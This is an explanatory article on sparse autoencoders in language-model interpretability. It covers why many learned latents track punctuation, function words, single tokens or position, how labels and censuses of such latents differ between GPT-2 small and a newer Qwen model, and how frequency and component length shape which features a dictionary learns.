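# Punctuation, function words and position in sparse autoencoders for language models

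## What does a sparse autoencoder learn, and what makes a feature low-level?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a language model, in the hope of breaking that activity into parts a person can recognise. Some of these parts follow topics or ideas, but many track something much plainer, such as a comma, the word "the", the 19 in COVID-19 or the first word of a text. Researchers still disagree about whether these plain parts show a flaw in the method, a fact about language models or a fact about text. The answer depends on what the autoencoder computes and on how anyone decides that a part is "low-level".

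### From text to activations

A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens, each a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. It turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, each token has a running vector, called the residual stream, that every layer uses as input and adds to. An activation is the vector the model computes for one token at one layer. It reflects the earlier text as well as the token, because the layers move information from earlier tokens to later ones.

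Reading an activation one neuron (one number) at a time mostly fails. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023), a study of a one-layer transformer from the AI company Anthropic, describes one neuron that responds to a mixture of academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. The proposed explanation is superposition, in which the model represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own combination of neurons. This can work because most features are absent from most tokens, so few of them interfere with each other at once.

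If the superposition account is right, the units worth interpreting are directions in activation space, and they outnumber the neurons. A dictionary is a list of such directions. Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries of between 512 and 131,072 directions on a layer of 512 neurons. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, trained dictionaries on the residual stream instead, with up to 16 million directions for OpenAI's GPT-4.

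### Encoder, decoder and loss

Write x for an activation. The encoder turns it into a longer vector f, with one entry for each latent (each unit of the autoencoder):

f = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

Here W_enc is a matrix of learned weights, b_enc is a learned offset, and σ is a function that sets many entries to zero. The simplest choice is ReLU, which replaces every negative number with zero. The decoder then tries to rebuild the activation from f:

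x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

Each column of W_dec is one direction of the dictionary, so the decoder does nothing more than add up directions, each multiplied by the strength at which its latent fires, plus a constant. (Published versions often subtract b_dec from x before encoding. This changes nothing of substance, since b_enc can absorb the difference.)

Training adjusts the weights to make the following loss small, on average, over a very large number of activations:

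L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖f‖₁

The squared distance between x and x̂ is the reconstruction error. The other term, the L1 penalty, is the sum of all the latents' strengths times a chosen constant λ. Shu, Wu and colleagues (2025) note in *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* that without this penalty, the network could copy its input without separating anything. Gao and colleagues dropped the penalty and used a rule called TopK, which keeps the k largest entries of f and sets the rest to zero. They trained on reconstruction error alone.

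A toy case with invented numbers shows the arithmetic. Suppose activations have three numbers and the dictionary has four directions:

- d₁ = (1, 0, 0), which stands for "this token is a comma"
- d₂ = (0, 0.6, 0.8), which stands for "this text is a contract"
- d₃ = (0, 1, 0) and d₄ = (0, 0, 1), which stand for other things

The model reads a comma in a contract and produces x = (3, 1.4, 1.45). Suppose the encoder uses the same four directions as its weights, with all offsets at zero, so the four latents score 3, 2, 1.4 and 1.45. With k = 2, only the comma latent and the contract latent stay active, and the decoder returns 3d₁ + 2d₂ = (3, 1.2, 1.6). The reconstruction error is 0.2² + 0.15² = 0.0625, which is small beside the squared length of x (about 13). Under the L1 version, the same two latents would add 5λ to the loss. That penalty also shrinks the activations slightly. At λ = 0.1, the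 loss is lowest when the comma latent fires at 2.95 instead of 3. Gao and colleagues give this shrinkage as one reason to prefer TopK.

Neither loss measures meaning. Training favors latents that reduce reconstruction error while keeping few latents active, and a latent for commas can do that as well as a latent for contracts.

### How a latent gets its label

Training produces numbered latents without names. To name one, a researcher runs a large body of text through the language model and collects the passages on which the latent fires most strongly. A person, or more often another language model, reads the passages and writes a short explanation. To score an explanation, Bricken and colleagues gave it to Anthropic's model Claude with 60 unseen snippets of nine tokens each, had Claude guess how strongly the latent fired on each of the 540 tokens, and computed the rank correlation between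 the guesses and the true values. They also had Claude predict from the explanation which next tokens the latent makes more likely. By these measures and a human rater's judgment, latents were easier to interpret than neurons.

The procedure has weaknesses that matter a lot here. The passages that activate a latent most strongly can make it look more specific than it is. One latent in the Anthropic study responds to Arabic script. Where it fires strongly, 98% of the tokens are Arabic, but where it barely fires, only 25% are. A label can also be too broad and still score well. Gao and colleagues describe a unit that fires at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". The explanation "fires on *stop*" scored highly because the scoring method gave little weight to false positives.

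The instructions to the labelling model matter as well. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Token Scale*, were comparing autoencoders that work on passages with others that work on tokens, so they told their labelling model to summarise the topic, style or function of whole 128-token passages and not to search for a trigger token. Under those instructions, a latent for semicolons could be labelled as one for academic prose. They guard against overly broad labels by showing a judge model four passages on which the latent is active and four on which it is not, and a label that fits all eight scores zero. The academic-prose label could still score well if the inactive passages happened to be chat logs.

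So a label alone is poor evidence of whether a latent is low-level. Editing the text and checking how the latent's activation changes gives better evidence.

### Kinds of low-level feature

A feature is low-level when the surface form of the text determines where its latent fires, so someone could predict this without following what the text is about. Six overlapping kinds of low-level feature recur in the literature.

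The simplest low-level features each respond to a single token. In their smallest dictionary, Bricken and colleagues found many latents that each fire on one token and seemingly on every instance of it, such as the " P" in "Pattern" when the model reads that word as two tokens. A latent counts as a single-token feature if close to 100% of its firing falls on the token and close to 100% of the token's occurrences make it fire.

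An n-gram feature depends on a short sequence of tokens. Examples are the latent that predicts the "19" in "COVID-19" and the "don't stop" unit. To test for such features, Gao and colleagues take a passage that activates the latent and find the shortest ending that still activates it at least half as strongly. They then replace the remaining tokens one at a time with a padding token to see which ones matter. This produces a pattern with wildcards, and they can check how often its matches coincide with the latent's activations on new text.

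One punctuation latent in the Anthropic dictionaries fires on the underscores in variable names such as ARRAY_MAX_VALUE. The natural way to test for such latents is to add or remove the mark and keep the words the same. In *Parts-of-Speech as Emergent Categories in SAE Latent Space*, Bondielli, Passaro and colleagues (2026) added an adjective and then a punctuation mark to short sentences such as "There is a dog", and found that each new token mostly activated its own latents.

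Function words, such as "the", have a mainly grammatical role. One of the larger Anthropic dictionaries has over a hundred latents that respond mainly to "the". If a latent stops firing when "a" replaces "the", it tracks the word, but if it keeps firing, it may track determiners as a class. Bondielli and colleagues varied their templates in this way. When the determiner was always "the", the latents for determiners showed a single activation value, and a richer pattern appeared only when they added "a", "an" and bare plurals. They take this as a sign that a few latents for particular word forms can cover a small grammatical class without an abstract notion of "determiner".

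Part of speech is the hardest kind to match to individual latents. *Analyzing (In)Abilities of SAEs via Formal Languages* (2024) reports latents that represent adjectives, verbs, adverbs and conjunctions in a model trained on a fragment of English. Bondielli and colleagues found no such one-to-one match in Llama-3-8B, a full-scale model from Meta. They could sort tokens into word classes with 498 of the about 131,000 latents nearly as well as with all of them, but each class depended on a group of latents that also fired on other classes.

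To test for memorised words, they gave every word a random class and trained a classifier on those labels. The classifier reached 54% accuracy, against 88% with the real classes, and they conclude that word identity plays a minor role. That seems too strong, because a classifier that saw only the model's input embeddings, which carry no context, also reached 88%. Most of what the latents reveal about word class is therefore available from the token alone.

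Position features depend on where a token appears. In the same experiments, some latents fired on the first word of the sentence, whatever it was. When the researchers put another word in front, these latents fired on that word instead. Gao and colleagues use a similar check, inserting a padding token at the start of the text. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) finds position latents even among dense latents, which are active on a large share of all tokens.

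### Semantic features and the cases in between

A semantic feature follows meaning or topic across different wordings. Wang and colleagues illustrate the contrast using backtracking, the step in reasoning where a writer abandons one plan for another. "The route is blocked; let's return and try another" is backtracking without the word "wait", while "Please wait by the entrance" has the word but no backtracking. Their test uses two kinds of rewritten passage, one that keeps the reasoning but removes the telltale words, and one that keeps the words but removes the reasoning. A semantic latent should fire on the first and not on the second.

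They also use a cheaper rubric to classify latents in bulk. A judge model reads ten passages that strongly activate a latent, and labels it semantic if one coherent concept explains at least six of them and no single surface rule does. Surface rules include exact tokens, fixed phrases, punctuation, local syntax and named entities. Counting named entities is debatable, because a latent that activated on one politician's nicknames, job titles and name in other alphabets would hardly be tracking surface form.

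Many latents fit neither description. In a dictionary of 512, Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic found one that fires most strongly on "the" in mathematical prose. It depends on both the word and the mathematical context, though it also fires on words such as "special" and "this" when a noun phrase follows. It makes the model more likely to output words like "denominator" and "theorem". In larger dictionaries, narrower versions replace it, including one that fires in machine-learning text and makes "dataset" and "classifier" more likely. The team calls such latents token-in-context features, and was surprised by how many there were.

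Bricken and colleagues offer two explanations for latents that represent a token in a particular context, such as "the" in mathematics. The language model may represent the combination as a unit of its own, because that allows sharper predictions than adding a general prediction for "the" to a general prediction for mathematics. Alternatively, the sparsity penalty may create the combination. In the toy example, a single latent pointing along 3d₁ + 2d₂, for "comma in a contract", would reconstruct the activation as well as the two separate latents, with a total strength of about 3.6 instead of 5. Both the L1 penalty and a small k favour the merged latent. Bricken and colleagues expect the first explanation to hold at least in part. The number of low-level features therefore depends heavily on how token-in-context latents are classified, and a rubric that looks only at strongly activating passages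 could easily classify "the" in mathematics as a mathematics feature.

### Four meanings of "first"

Researchers often remark that low-level features come first. The remark can refer to four different orderings, each with its own experiment.

| "First" in the sense of | What the experiment varies | What it holds fixed |
|---|---|---|
| During the dictionary's training | How long the autoencoder has trained | The language model, the layer and the dictionary's size |
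| As dictionaries grow | The number of latents | The language model and the layer |
| By layer | The layer that supplies the activations | The finished language model and the dictionary's size |
| During the language model's own training | How much text the language model has trained on | The model's design, the layer and the dictionary's size |

A result about one ordering does not carry over to the others. A comma latent might appear in the smallest dictionary but form late in the dictionary's training. It might also dominate the lowest layer of a finished model whose early checkpoints made no use of commas.

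## How many latents respond to particular tokens?

Each of these orderings describes a change in the share of low-level latents. Published figures for that share in the same finished dictionary range from about a third to three quarters, because "responds to a token" can be defined in several ways.

### Counts for GPT-2 small

The most detailed counts are for GPT-2 small, a 12-layer model that OpenAI released in 2019. In *Open Source Sparse Autoencoders for all Residual Stream Layers of GPT2-Small*, Bloom (2024) published one dictionary for the residual stream at each layer. Each dictionary has 24,576 latents, 32 for each dimension of the residual stream, and was trained on 300 million tokens of web text with an L1 penalty. At layer 8, counting from zero, an average of about 65 latents fire per token.

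Dooms and Wilhelm (2024), in *Tokenized SAEs*, estimated that 35% to 45% of the latents in Bloom's dictionaries reconstruct common unigrams and that almost 70% reconstruct common bigrams. A latent reconstructs a unigram if it mainly supplies the part of an activation that comes from one particular token. The groups overlap because a latent for "the" also helps reconstruct "of the" and "in the". Dooms and Wilhelm suspect that such latents reflect how often tokens occur in the training text more than anything interesting inside the model.

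The basic test in *Tokenized SAEs* gives GPT-2 the marker that opens every text, followed by a single token, and records which latents fire on that token. This is repeated for every token in the vocabulary. The test keeps the marker because the model's attention heads, which move information between tokens, attend to it by default. A longer post with the same title explains that GPT-2 behaves strangely without it.

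At layer 8, 76% of the latents activate on at least one isolated token. This criterion is easy to meet because GPT-2's vocabulary has 50,257 tokens. If each token activated only ten latents, there would be about 500,000 activations, or an average of roughly 20 per latent. A latent could also meet the criterion because of one odd token that almost never appears in real text.

Dooms and Wilhelm therefore asked whether a latent's response to isolated tokens predicts which tokens it fires on in longer prompts. Among the 76% of latents that respond to some token in isolation, the token with the strongest response was a correct prediction for 39%, and at least one of the activating tokens was correct for 66%. These are about 30% and 50% of the whole dictionary. Another 26% of all latents respond to some token in isolation, but that response does not predict what they do in running text. The 50%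 is a better estimate than the 76% of how many latents follow particular tokens, though it is still generous because a latent that responds to many tokens needs only one match to count.

Dooms and Wilhelm also read the first 21 latents at layer 8 by hand. Grouped by their descriptions, the latents look like this:

| What the latent responds to | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| One token or word | 9 | "in", "told", "With", "recipe" |
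| A set of single tokens | 4 | numbers; "weeks", "months" and "years"; "solved", "addressed" and "resolved" |
| A set of token pairs | 3 | the "s" in "20s"; the token after "sorry" |
| Tokens or pairs, together with wider context | 2 | adjectives about fame; phrases of cause such as "due to" |
| Wider context, or unclear | 3 | separators and times |

Nine of 21 is 43%, which falls within the 35% to 45% estimate, although 21 latents are far too few to confirm it. The second row complicates a single count. A person could predict where the "solved" latent fires from the token alone, so it is low-level by the usual definition, but the three words it responds to share a meaning. Dooms and Wilhelm argue that this is typical: the most common tokens each get their own latent, while less common ones share a latent with tokens of similar meaning. A count of token latents will therefore include many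 that respond to small groups of synonyms.

### What isolated tokens cannot show

A latent that fires on an isolated token may respond to much more in context. The discussion below the longer *Tokenized SAEs* post describes a latent for the Golden Gate Bridge that fires separately on "Golden", "Gate" and "Bridge" when the right words come before them. It also reports that latents of this kind tended not to fire directly in some autoencoders whose encoders could not use the directions for single tokens. The word the model has just read is part of the evidence for a famous landmark, so a latent can depend on token identity without being about a token.

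The same post also raises the problem of position. The test always puts the token immediately after the opening marker. A latent that fires more readily at the start of a text might respond to many tokens there and look like a token latent, while one that fires only later in a text would respond to none.

Dooms and Wilhelm also tried longer inputs, using the 212,000 most common n-grams of up to six tokens. A minority of the layer-8 latents responded to none of them. On inspection, these latents showed more interesting semantic behaviour than the rest, as one would expect if they depend on text further back.

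The size of this group is uncertain. The longer post reports that about 24% of the layer-8 latents respond to no short n-gram, but the paper gives the same 24% for latents that no *single* token activates. Some of the latents that no single token activates should respond to longer n-grams, so the true share is probably below 24%. The latents in this group are also not necessarily semantic. A latent that fires only deep into a text, or only when a token repeats one from several sentences earlier, would not fire on a six-token input either.

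### Three latents from the public dictionaries

Neuronpedia, a website for browsing published dictionaries, shows Bloom's latents with labels written by language models. It also lists the output tokens that each latent's direction makes most likely.

One latent at layer 2 fires on 1.4% of tokens, and all three of its labels describe commas. It raises the probability of words that often follow a comma, such as "albeit", "namely", "although" and "however".

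A comma latent at layer 8 is harder to describe. Of its four labels on Neuronpedia, two are about commas in sports news, one is only about sports events and one is only about punctuation. The tokens it makes more likely include "whilst", "organising", "apologise" and "recognise". Commas in British prose, much of it perhaps football reporting, would explain both the labels and these tokens, but none of the labels refers to British English. If a lone comma is enough to activate this latent, it belongs in the same class as the layer 2 latent under the one-token test.

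The third latent, at layer 11, concerns sentence openings. One of its labels on Neuronpedia is "the word "The" at the beginning of sentences", and the other describes the word "the" together with phrases about problems or issues. The latent fires on 0.041% of tokens, or about one in 2,400, which is probably too rare for it to cover every sentence that opens with "The". Something else must restrict when it fires, but the tokens it makes more likely ("Catalog", "esa", "cms") don't show what. Testing isolated tokens would not help either, because every token in that test opens its text, so the test cannot separate "The" at the start of a sentence from "The" in the middle of one.

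### A blinded census on a newer model

GPT-2 small is old and very small by current standards. In September 2026, Wang and colleagues published a census for Qwen3.5-9B-Base, a nine-billion-parameter model that Alibaba released that February. Their standard dictionary has 65,536 latents and was trained on layer-21 activations from one billion tokens of text. It uses BatchTopK, a version of TopK that limits the total number of active latents across a batch of tokens. An average of 128 latents fire per token, but the number can vary from token to token.

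The researchers drew 1,000 latents at random from the whole dictionary and applied their ten-passage rubric to each, with DeepSeek V4 Flash as the judge. A latent's ten passages each came from a different document outside the training data. The judge did not know which kind of autoencoder the latent came from, what its number was or how strongly it had fired. It then gave the latent one of three levels:

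- **Level 0:** no reusable rule covers at least six of the ten passages.
- **Level 1:** a single surface rule, which needs no context, explains at least eight.
- **Level 2:** one coherent concept, either semantic or functional, is the best explanation for at least six.

To pass, a latent had to reach level 2 without a surface rule that was sufficient by itself.

Of the 1,000 latents, 172 passed, or 17.2%. Chance in the drawing of the sample would put the share for the whole dictionary somewhere between about 15% and 20%. The result does not seem to be a quirk of BatchTopK, since a second token-level dictionary, trained to describe neighbouring tokens in similar ways, scored 16.8%. (Dictionaries trained on whole passages scored higher.)

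The other 82.8% combines the level-0 latents, the level-1 latents and any level-2 latents for which a surface rule was also sufficient, so the census does not show that all of these are surface features. A latent is at level 0 when the judge found no rule of any kind for it. Such a latent may respond to a mixture of unrelated things, or to something real that ten passages do not reveal. As written, none of the levels fits a surface rule that covers six or seven passages.

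The total includes every sampled latent, even those that rarely or never fire. Latents that never fire hardly affect the result. Wang and colleagues report that at any point they checked, fewer than 0.025% of latents (about 16 in the entire dictionary) had been silent for the previous ten million tokens. Latents that rarely fire could matter more, because one that fires twice in ten million tokens counts as active by this measure but can hardly supply ten strong passages from ten different documents.

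The judge receives 128-token passages without activation values. If nothing marks the token on which a latent fired, a comma latent would be hard to recognise, because nearly every passage of that length contains commas, full stops and the word "the". The judge might put such a latent at level 0 instead of level 1, or even count it as a concept if its strongest passages happened to share a topic, which is the same risk as with "the" in mathematics. The 17.2% could therefore be too high as well as too low.

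### Why the counts differ

Much of the difference comes from the definition. The one-token test measures whether any token can activate a latent, while the census records whether a concept best explains the latent's strongest passages. A latent can meet both criteria: the one for "solved", "addressed" and "resolved" responds to isolated tokens, and a judge could reasonably call it a latent for solving problems. The difference between GPT-2's 76% and Qwen's 82.8% is therefore not evidence that newer models have more token latents.

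Dictionary size changes the count even when the model and the layer stay the same. Dooms and Wilhelm counted how many isolated tokens strongly activate each latent in dictionaries of increasing size for layer 8 of GPT-2 small. The smallest dictionaries are too small to have latents for individual tokens or small sets of them. Medium-sized dictionaries have latents for several tokens at once, and in the largest ones, many latents respond to specific tokens. Someone who measured only a small dictionary would find few single-token latents and might wrongly attribute this to the model. Bloom's dictionaries are also larger relative to the activation than the Qwen dictionary, with 32 latents for each number in an activation rather than 16.

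How researchers train the dictionary seems to matter too. In a blind comparison at layer 8, Dooms and Wilhelm scored 20 latents from each of several dictionaries for complexity, from 1 for single tokens to 5 for deep semantics. Bloom's dictionary averaged 2.5. They had also trained two ordinary dictionaries themselves, half the size and on different web text. The one trained with a sparsity penalty averaged 1.1, and the one trained with TopK averaged 1.7. They warn against relying on such small samples. Still, with a mean of 1.1, almost every latent they read in that dictionary must have been a single-token latent, and someone who had started with it would have formed a much poorer impression of GPT-2.

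In GPT-2 small, single tokens activate latents most often in the early layers, and common bigrams do so in the later layers. By then, attention has combined neighbouring tokens, including the pieces of words split into two or more tokens. Dooms and Wilhelm saw a similar change across layers when they took the passage that activated each latent most strongly and cut it down to its last few tokens. At layer 5, very short endings still activated the latents at least weakly, but at layer 10 some latents needed more text.

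The model probably matters too. *Single-Token Features as Extreme Monosemanticity*, a study of five models, found that single-token latents are concentrated in the lowest layer and become much rarer as scale increases, which is a good reason not to apply the GPT-2 percentages to a current model. The study does not show how much of the gap between the two counts comes from the model and how much from the test. Running the one-token test on the Qwen dictionary and the census on Bloom's would separate these effects.

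## Why does training favour frequent tokens?

Ordinary dictionaries have many latents for particular tokens, whichever count is used. This may be because the training loss is an average over tokens. A latent that removes a moderate error from one token in 25 can lower the loss more than a latent that removes a larger error from one token in 1,000.

### What one latent saves

Suppose a property of the text, such as "this token is a comma", holds for a fraction p of tokens. Wherever it holds, it adds a component of length a to the activation, always in the same direction. Suppose also that this direction is orthogonal to all the others in the dictionary, so no other latent can reconstruct any part of it.

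Without a latent for the property, the autoencoder misses the whole component, which adds a² to the reconstruction error on each of these tokens. A latent that fires at strength c reduces that error to (a − c)², but the L1 penalty adds λc. The loss from this component is then

(a − c)² + λc

Its derivative with respect to c is −2(a − c) + λ, which is zero at c = a − λ/2. At that strength the loss is λa − λ²/4, so the latent saves a² − λa + λ²/4, or (a − λ/2)². The property holds for a fraction p of tokens, which makes the average saving

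p(a − λ/2)²

If a is smaller than λ/2, the best strength is zero and the latent does not reduce the loss. *Fixing Feature Suppression in SAEs*, a post on the forum LessWrong, derives the same pattern, in which the penalty lowers every strength by a constant amount and eliminates features weaker than that.

Here are three invented cases with λ = 1:

| Latent | p | a | Average saving |
|---|---|---|---|
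| Comma | 0.04 | 5 | 0.81 |
| Topic | 0.001 | 5 | 0.02 |
| Topic with a stronger component | 0.001 | 10 | 0.09 |

Doubling the length of the topic's component more than quadruples the saving, but the comma latent still saves nine times as much. The topic's component would need a length of about 29 for the two savings to be equal.

The comma latent keeps its advantage without the penalty. With λ = 0 the saving is pa², and the comma latent beats the stronger topic latent by 1 to 0.1, about the same ratio as with the penalty. Methods that correct the strengths lowered by the penalty therefore still favour frequent properties. *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, 2024) presents one such method, the gated autoencoder, which separates the choice of active latents from the estimate of their strengths. TopK has no penalty, so it does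 not lower the strengths in this way. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) reports a test that kept each autoencoder's choice of active latents and recomputed only the strengths. Under L1 the strengths rose by almost a quarter on average, which closed 91% of the reconstruction gap, while under TopK the average did not change.

### From one latent to a whole dictionary

A dictionary with N latents has the lowest loss when those latents represent the N properties that lower the loss most. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025) derive in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* that if all properties are equally strong, the best dictionary has one latent for each of the N most frequent properties. A larger dictionary adds latents for rarer ones. They assume that each latent represents a single property and that different properties have orthogonal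 directions, but they acknowledge that real activations break both assumptions.

A new latent saves less if its direction is not at right angles to that of a latent that is already active. For example, the comma latent may be active on a token that also has a topic component. If the cosine of the angle between the two directions is s, the comma latent can rebuild part of the topic component by firing a little more strongly. Ignoring the penalty, a new topic latent then saves only (1 − s²)a², which at s = 0.6 is 64% of the saving at right angles.

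Properties that often occur together cause a different problem. In the earlier example from *Towards Monosemanticity*, one latent covers both "the" and the mathematical context. *Toy Models of Feature Absorption in SAEs*, a study of artificial activations, shows a related effect called absorption. A latent for a general property stops firing on some tokens that have the property, because a latent for a more specific property has taken over its component. A comma latent might stop firing in contracts once the dictionary has a latent for commas in contracts. The general latent then has a smaller p than the property it represents.

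Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, prove a result that doesn't require features to be at right angles to each other. They assume that each activation is a sum of a few features from a fixed set. A well-trained dictionary of size m then recovers any feature whose frequency is at least C times the combined frequency of all features outside the m most frequent, where C is a constant. Their main proof also assumes that, for any two features, each sometimes occurs without the other, and that the researcher picks a suitable number of active latents. It restricts how features' strengths can vary, so it doesn't cover cases where a rare feature is much stronger than a common one.

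On the account so far, each property gets about one latent at most, but a frequent property may get many more. Michaud and colleagues trained autoencoders on points around a circle, a property with two dimensions instead of one, and the loss kept falling slightly as dozens of latents divided the circle into smaller and smaller arcs. In a simulation where the most frequent feature showed a more extreme version of this behaviour, a dictionary of 100 million latents covered only 3 million features. They do not know whether this happens in real dictionaries, and some of their other artificial shapes needed few latents. But it would be consistent with the hundred or so latents for "the" in one of Anthropic's dictionaries, if the component for "the" varies with its context.

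Artificial activations also allow a cleaner test of frequency. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, built activations of 100 numbers from 3,200 known features, with about 20 active at a time, and gave each autoencoder exactly 3,200 latents. When all the features were equally frequent, a TopK autoencoder recovered 99.9% of them. When their frequencies ranged from about 1 in 16 to 1 in 300,000, it recovered 43%, almost all of them among the most frequent. Every feature had the same distribution of strengths in both cases, so the unequal frequencies must account for the drop. Three other designs recovered only 7% to 9% with unequal frequencies, but they recovered almost nothing with equal ones, so they had some other problem as well.

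The formula alone does not explain this result, because the dictionary had room for every feature and a latent for a rare one would still have reduced the loss slightly. Training did not find those latents, perhaps because a feature that occurs once in 300,000 activations has little influence on the weights. *SynthSAEBench* (2026), a benchmark that also uses artificial activations, describes very rare features as hard to learn and very frequent ones as dominating the reconstruction loss.

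### When the number of active latents is fixed

Under TopK, activating a latent uses one of the k places available on that token and carries no other penalty. A component of length a is therefore worth reconstructing only if it is longer than the component it would displace.

Suppose k = 3 and the activation for one token has four components at right angles, with these lengths: 5 for the token's identity, 3 for the word before it, 2.5 for its part of speech and 2 for the topic of the passage. TopK keeps the three longest components and drops the topic, which leaves a squared error of 2² = 4. Keeping the topic instead of the part of speech would raise the error to 2.5² = 6.25. If the components have similar lengths at later tokens, TopK can drop the topic for the whole passage, even though the topic persists, because it makes a separate choice at every token.

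Token identity, by contrast, is part of what the autoencoder has to reconstruct at every position. Any one token may be rare, but the frequencies of all tokens in the vocabulary add up to 1, so details of the token compete for latents throughout a text, whatever its subject.

This argument is strongest when k is small. At k = 30, which Dooms and Wilhelm used for some of their GPT-2 dictionaries, there is probably room for more than the token's identity and grammar. The Qwen dictionary's average of 128 leaves even more. Under BatchTopK, a strong topic component on one token can also displace a weak grammatical detail on another.

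Sharing places across a batch can even favour rare features. *Distribution-Aware Feature Selection for SAEs* (2025) describes an "activation lottery", in which rare but strong features dominate the selection. Its artificial data include features with a strength of 1.0 on 2% of samples and others with a strength of 0.2 on 20% of samples. By the formula without a penalty, the saving is 0.02 for a rare feature and 0.008 for a common one, because it is proportional to frequency and to the square of strength.

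### How much of an activation comes from its last token

Both versions of the argument hold only if a token's identity makes up a large part of its activation. Dooms and Wilhelm tested this on about 38,000 prompts of 128 tokens each. They compared the residual stream at the last token of each prompt with what the same token produces by itself after the opening marker. They measured cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point in the same direction and 0 for vectors at right angles. The similarity was high in every model and layer they tested, including the later layers of Google's Gemma 2B. In GPT-2 small, the last three tokens were generally enough for a good approximation of the full activation.

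High cosine similarity is limited evidence, because any two activations will point in similar directions if all activations share a large offset. The decoder's constant b_dec can reconstruct that offset without using a latent.

Another measurement largely avoids this problem. For each prompt, Dooms and Wilhelm searched the whole vocabulary for the token whose isolated activation was most similar to the full one. At every layer of every model, the best match was the prompt's real last token, or the same word with different capitals or spacing, in more than 20% of cases. Gemma 2B has about 256,000 tokens, so guessing would almost never succeed. In a comment on their post, they report that the exact token was the best match 77% of the time at layer 5 of GPT-2 small and 35% of the time at layer 10. Replacing the isolated activations with one trained vector per token raised these figures to 98%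 and 88%. Token identity is therefore still easy to recover late in the model, though context increasingly obscures it.

Dooms and Wilhelm claim only that the last few tokens approximate an activation in terms of squared error. Replacing the real activation with this approximation makes the model's predictions worse. Reconstruction error measures only the length of the part that the approximation misses, which depends on earlier text. That part can be short and still matter a great deal to what the model does next.

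Dooms and Wilhelm also expected the objection that token identity might matter less in larger models. They replied that it remained prominent in the later layers of Gemma 2B. But Gemma 2B is a small model, and the finding that single-token latents become rarer with scale gives the objection some support.

### How uneven the text is

The other half of Dooms and Wilhelm's explanation is that some n-grams are far more common than others in the training text. In OpenWebText, a public collection of web pages, they found about 2,000 n-grams that occur more than a million times as often as an arbitrary n-gram. They compare the autoencoder to a classifier trained on classes of very unequal size, which learns the common classes well and underestimates the rare ones.

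The million-to-one ratio matters only if the last-token result holds. Beyond the first few positions of a text, an autoencoder hardly ever receives the same activation twice, because the earlier text differs. The many occurrences of "of the" can have a combined effect on training only because they produce similar activations.

The ratio also overstates how strongly training favours tokens over topics. An arbitrary n-gram is usually nonsense, so almost any real phrase is far more common. The relevant comparison is between the frequencies of a token and a topic, and in the invented example the comma was only 40 times as frequent as the topic.

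If frequent tokens shape the dictionary, it should reconstruct them better than rare ones. Dooms and Wilhelm tested this with isolated tokens at layers 5, 8 and 11 of GPT-2 small, using Bloom's dictionaries. Tokens that occurred more often in OpenWebText had lower reconstruction error and activated fewer latents. Both results are consistent with a dictionary in which only common tokens have dedicated latents. The effect was weaker for bigrams. Dooms and Wilhelm suggest this is because the most common bigrams consist of common tokens, which the dictionary already reconstructs well.

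These are correlations, and rare tokens differ from common ones in other ways. The language model was trained on fewer examples of them, so their activations might be harder to rebuild even for an autoencoder trained on a balanced sample. Changing the autoencoder's training text while keeping the language model the same would be more informative. Peng and colleagues did something close to this with two embedding models, which turn a whole text into a single vector. They trained dictionaries on different collections of text and found that between 26% and 59% of the directions in one dictionary had a close match in another. Features that were frequent in both collections were more likely to have a match.

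### Topics can be frequent too

Frequency alone cannot explain why tokens do so well, because topics can be common too. If 5% of a training set is about sport, and the model marks every token of those texts as belonging to a text about sport, then p = 0.05 for that feature, which is higher than the figure for commas in the invented example.

One of the latents that Dooms and Wilhelm read by hand responds to "recipe". If this word makes up one token in 50,000 and texts about food make up 1% of all tokens, the food feature is 500 times as frequent. With λ = 0, the component for "recipe" would then have to be about 22 times as long as the food component to reduce the loss as much.

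A dictionary of 24,576 latents may well have room for both tokens and topics. If so, the formula explains why each of them gets a latent, but the overall share of token latents depends on how many candidates of each kind there are. A vocabulary has tens of thousands of tokens, and common bigrams add many more candidates. Nobody knows how many topics have their own direction in GPT-2 small.

Component length must therefore account for much of the effect, and there is direct evidence that it can. In *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2025) gave GPT-2 small unfinished sentences in which one of two named people gives something to the other, and the model has to supply the recipient's name. If Mary and John are out shopping and John hands over a book, the right answer is "Mary". In one attention head, the vector that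 determines which earlier tokens the head attends to contains both names. They trained autoencoders with many settings on these vectors. The best settings produced latents for 85% of the names in Mary's role, but no setting produced them for more than about 10% of the names in John's role.

Every sentence has one name in each role, so frequency can hardly be the reason. But the components for Mary's role were slightly longer, and when Makelov and colleagues artificially shortened them, more latents for names in John's role appeared. The formula predicts the direction of this effect, but not that a small difference in length would produce such a lopsided result.

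Peng and colleagues used TopK autoencoders on embedding models, which in theory should give frequent features the same priority. But each vector represents a whole text, so there is no current token to rebuild. The largest dictionary for one of these models has a latent for food, a narrower one for potatoes and a still narrower one for hash browns. Some surface form remains, since a smaller dictionary has a latent for the prefix "ab". Embedding models also have a different purpose from language models, which may explain some of the difference in latents. Even so, a preference for frequent features can produce a dictionary with many topics if the vectors represent them strongly enough.

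For ordinary language models, we still need to know the length of a topic's component on each token of a passage. A model might carry "this is about food" at full strength on every comma and "the" of a recipe, or mainly on the words where it helps to predict what comes next. In the second case, both p and a would be smaller than the number of tokens in the passage suggests.

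## In what sense are low-level features learned first?

Low-level features come first in some of the four senses, though partly because of what researchers chose to measure. The evidence is strongest for the order across layers and the order during the language model's own training. Latents for single tokens often appear late as dictionary size increases. For the order within a dictionary's training, there is a theoretical expectation but very little data.

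### During the dictionary's training

No published study seems to sort latents by type at successive points in one training run. The expectation that low-level latents form first comes mainly from theory about simpler autoencoders.

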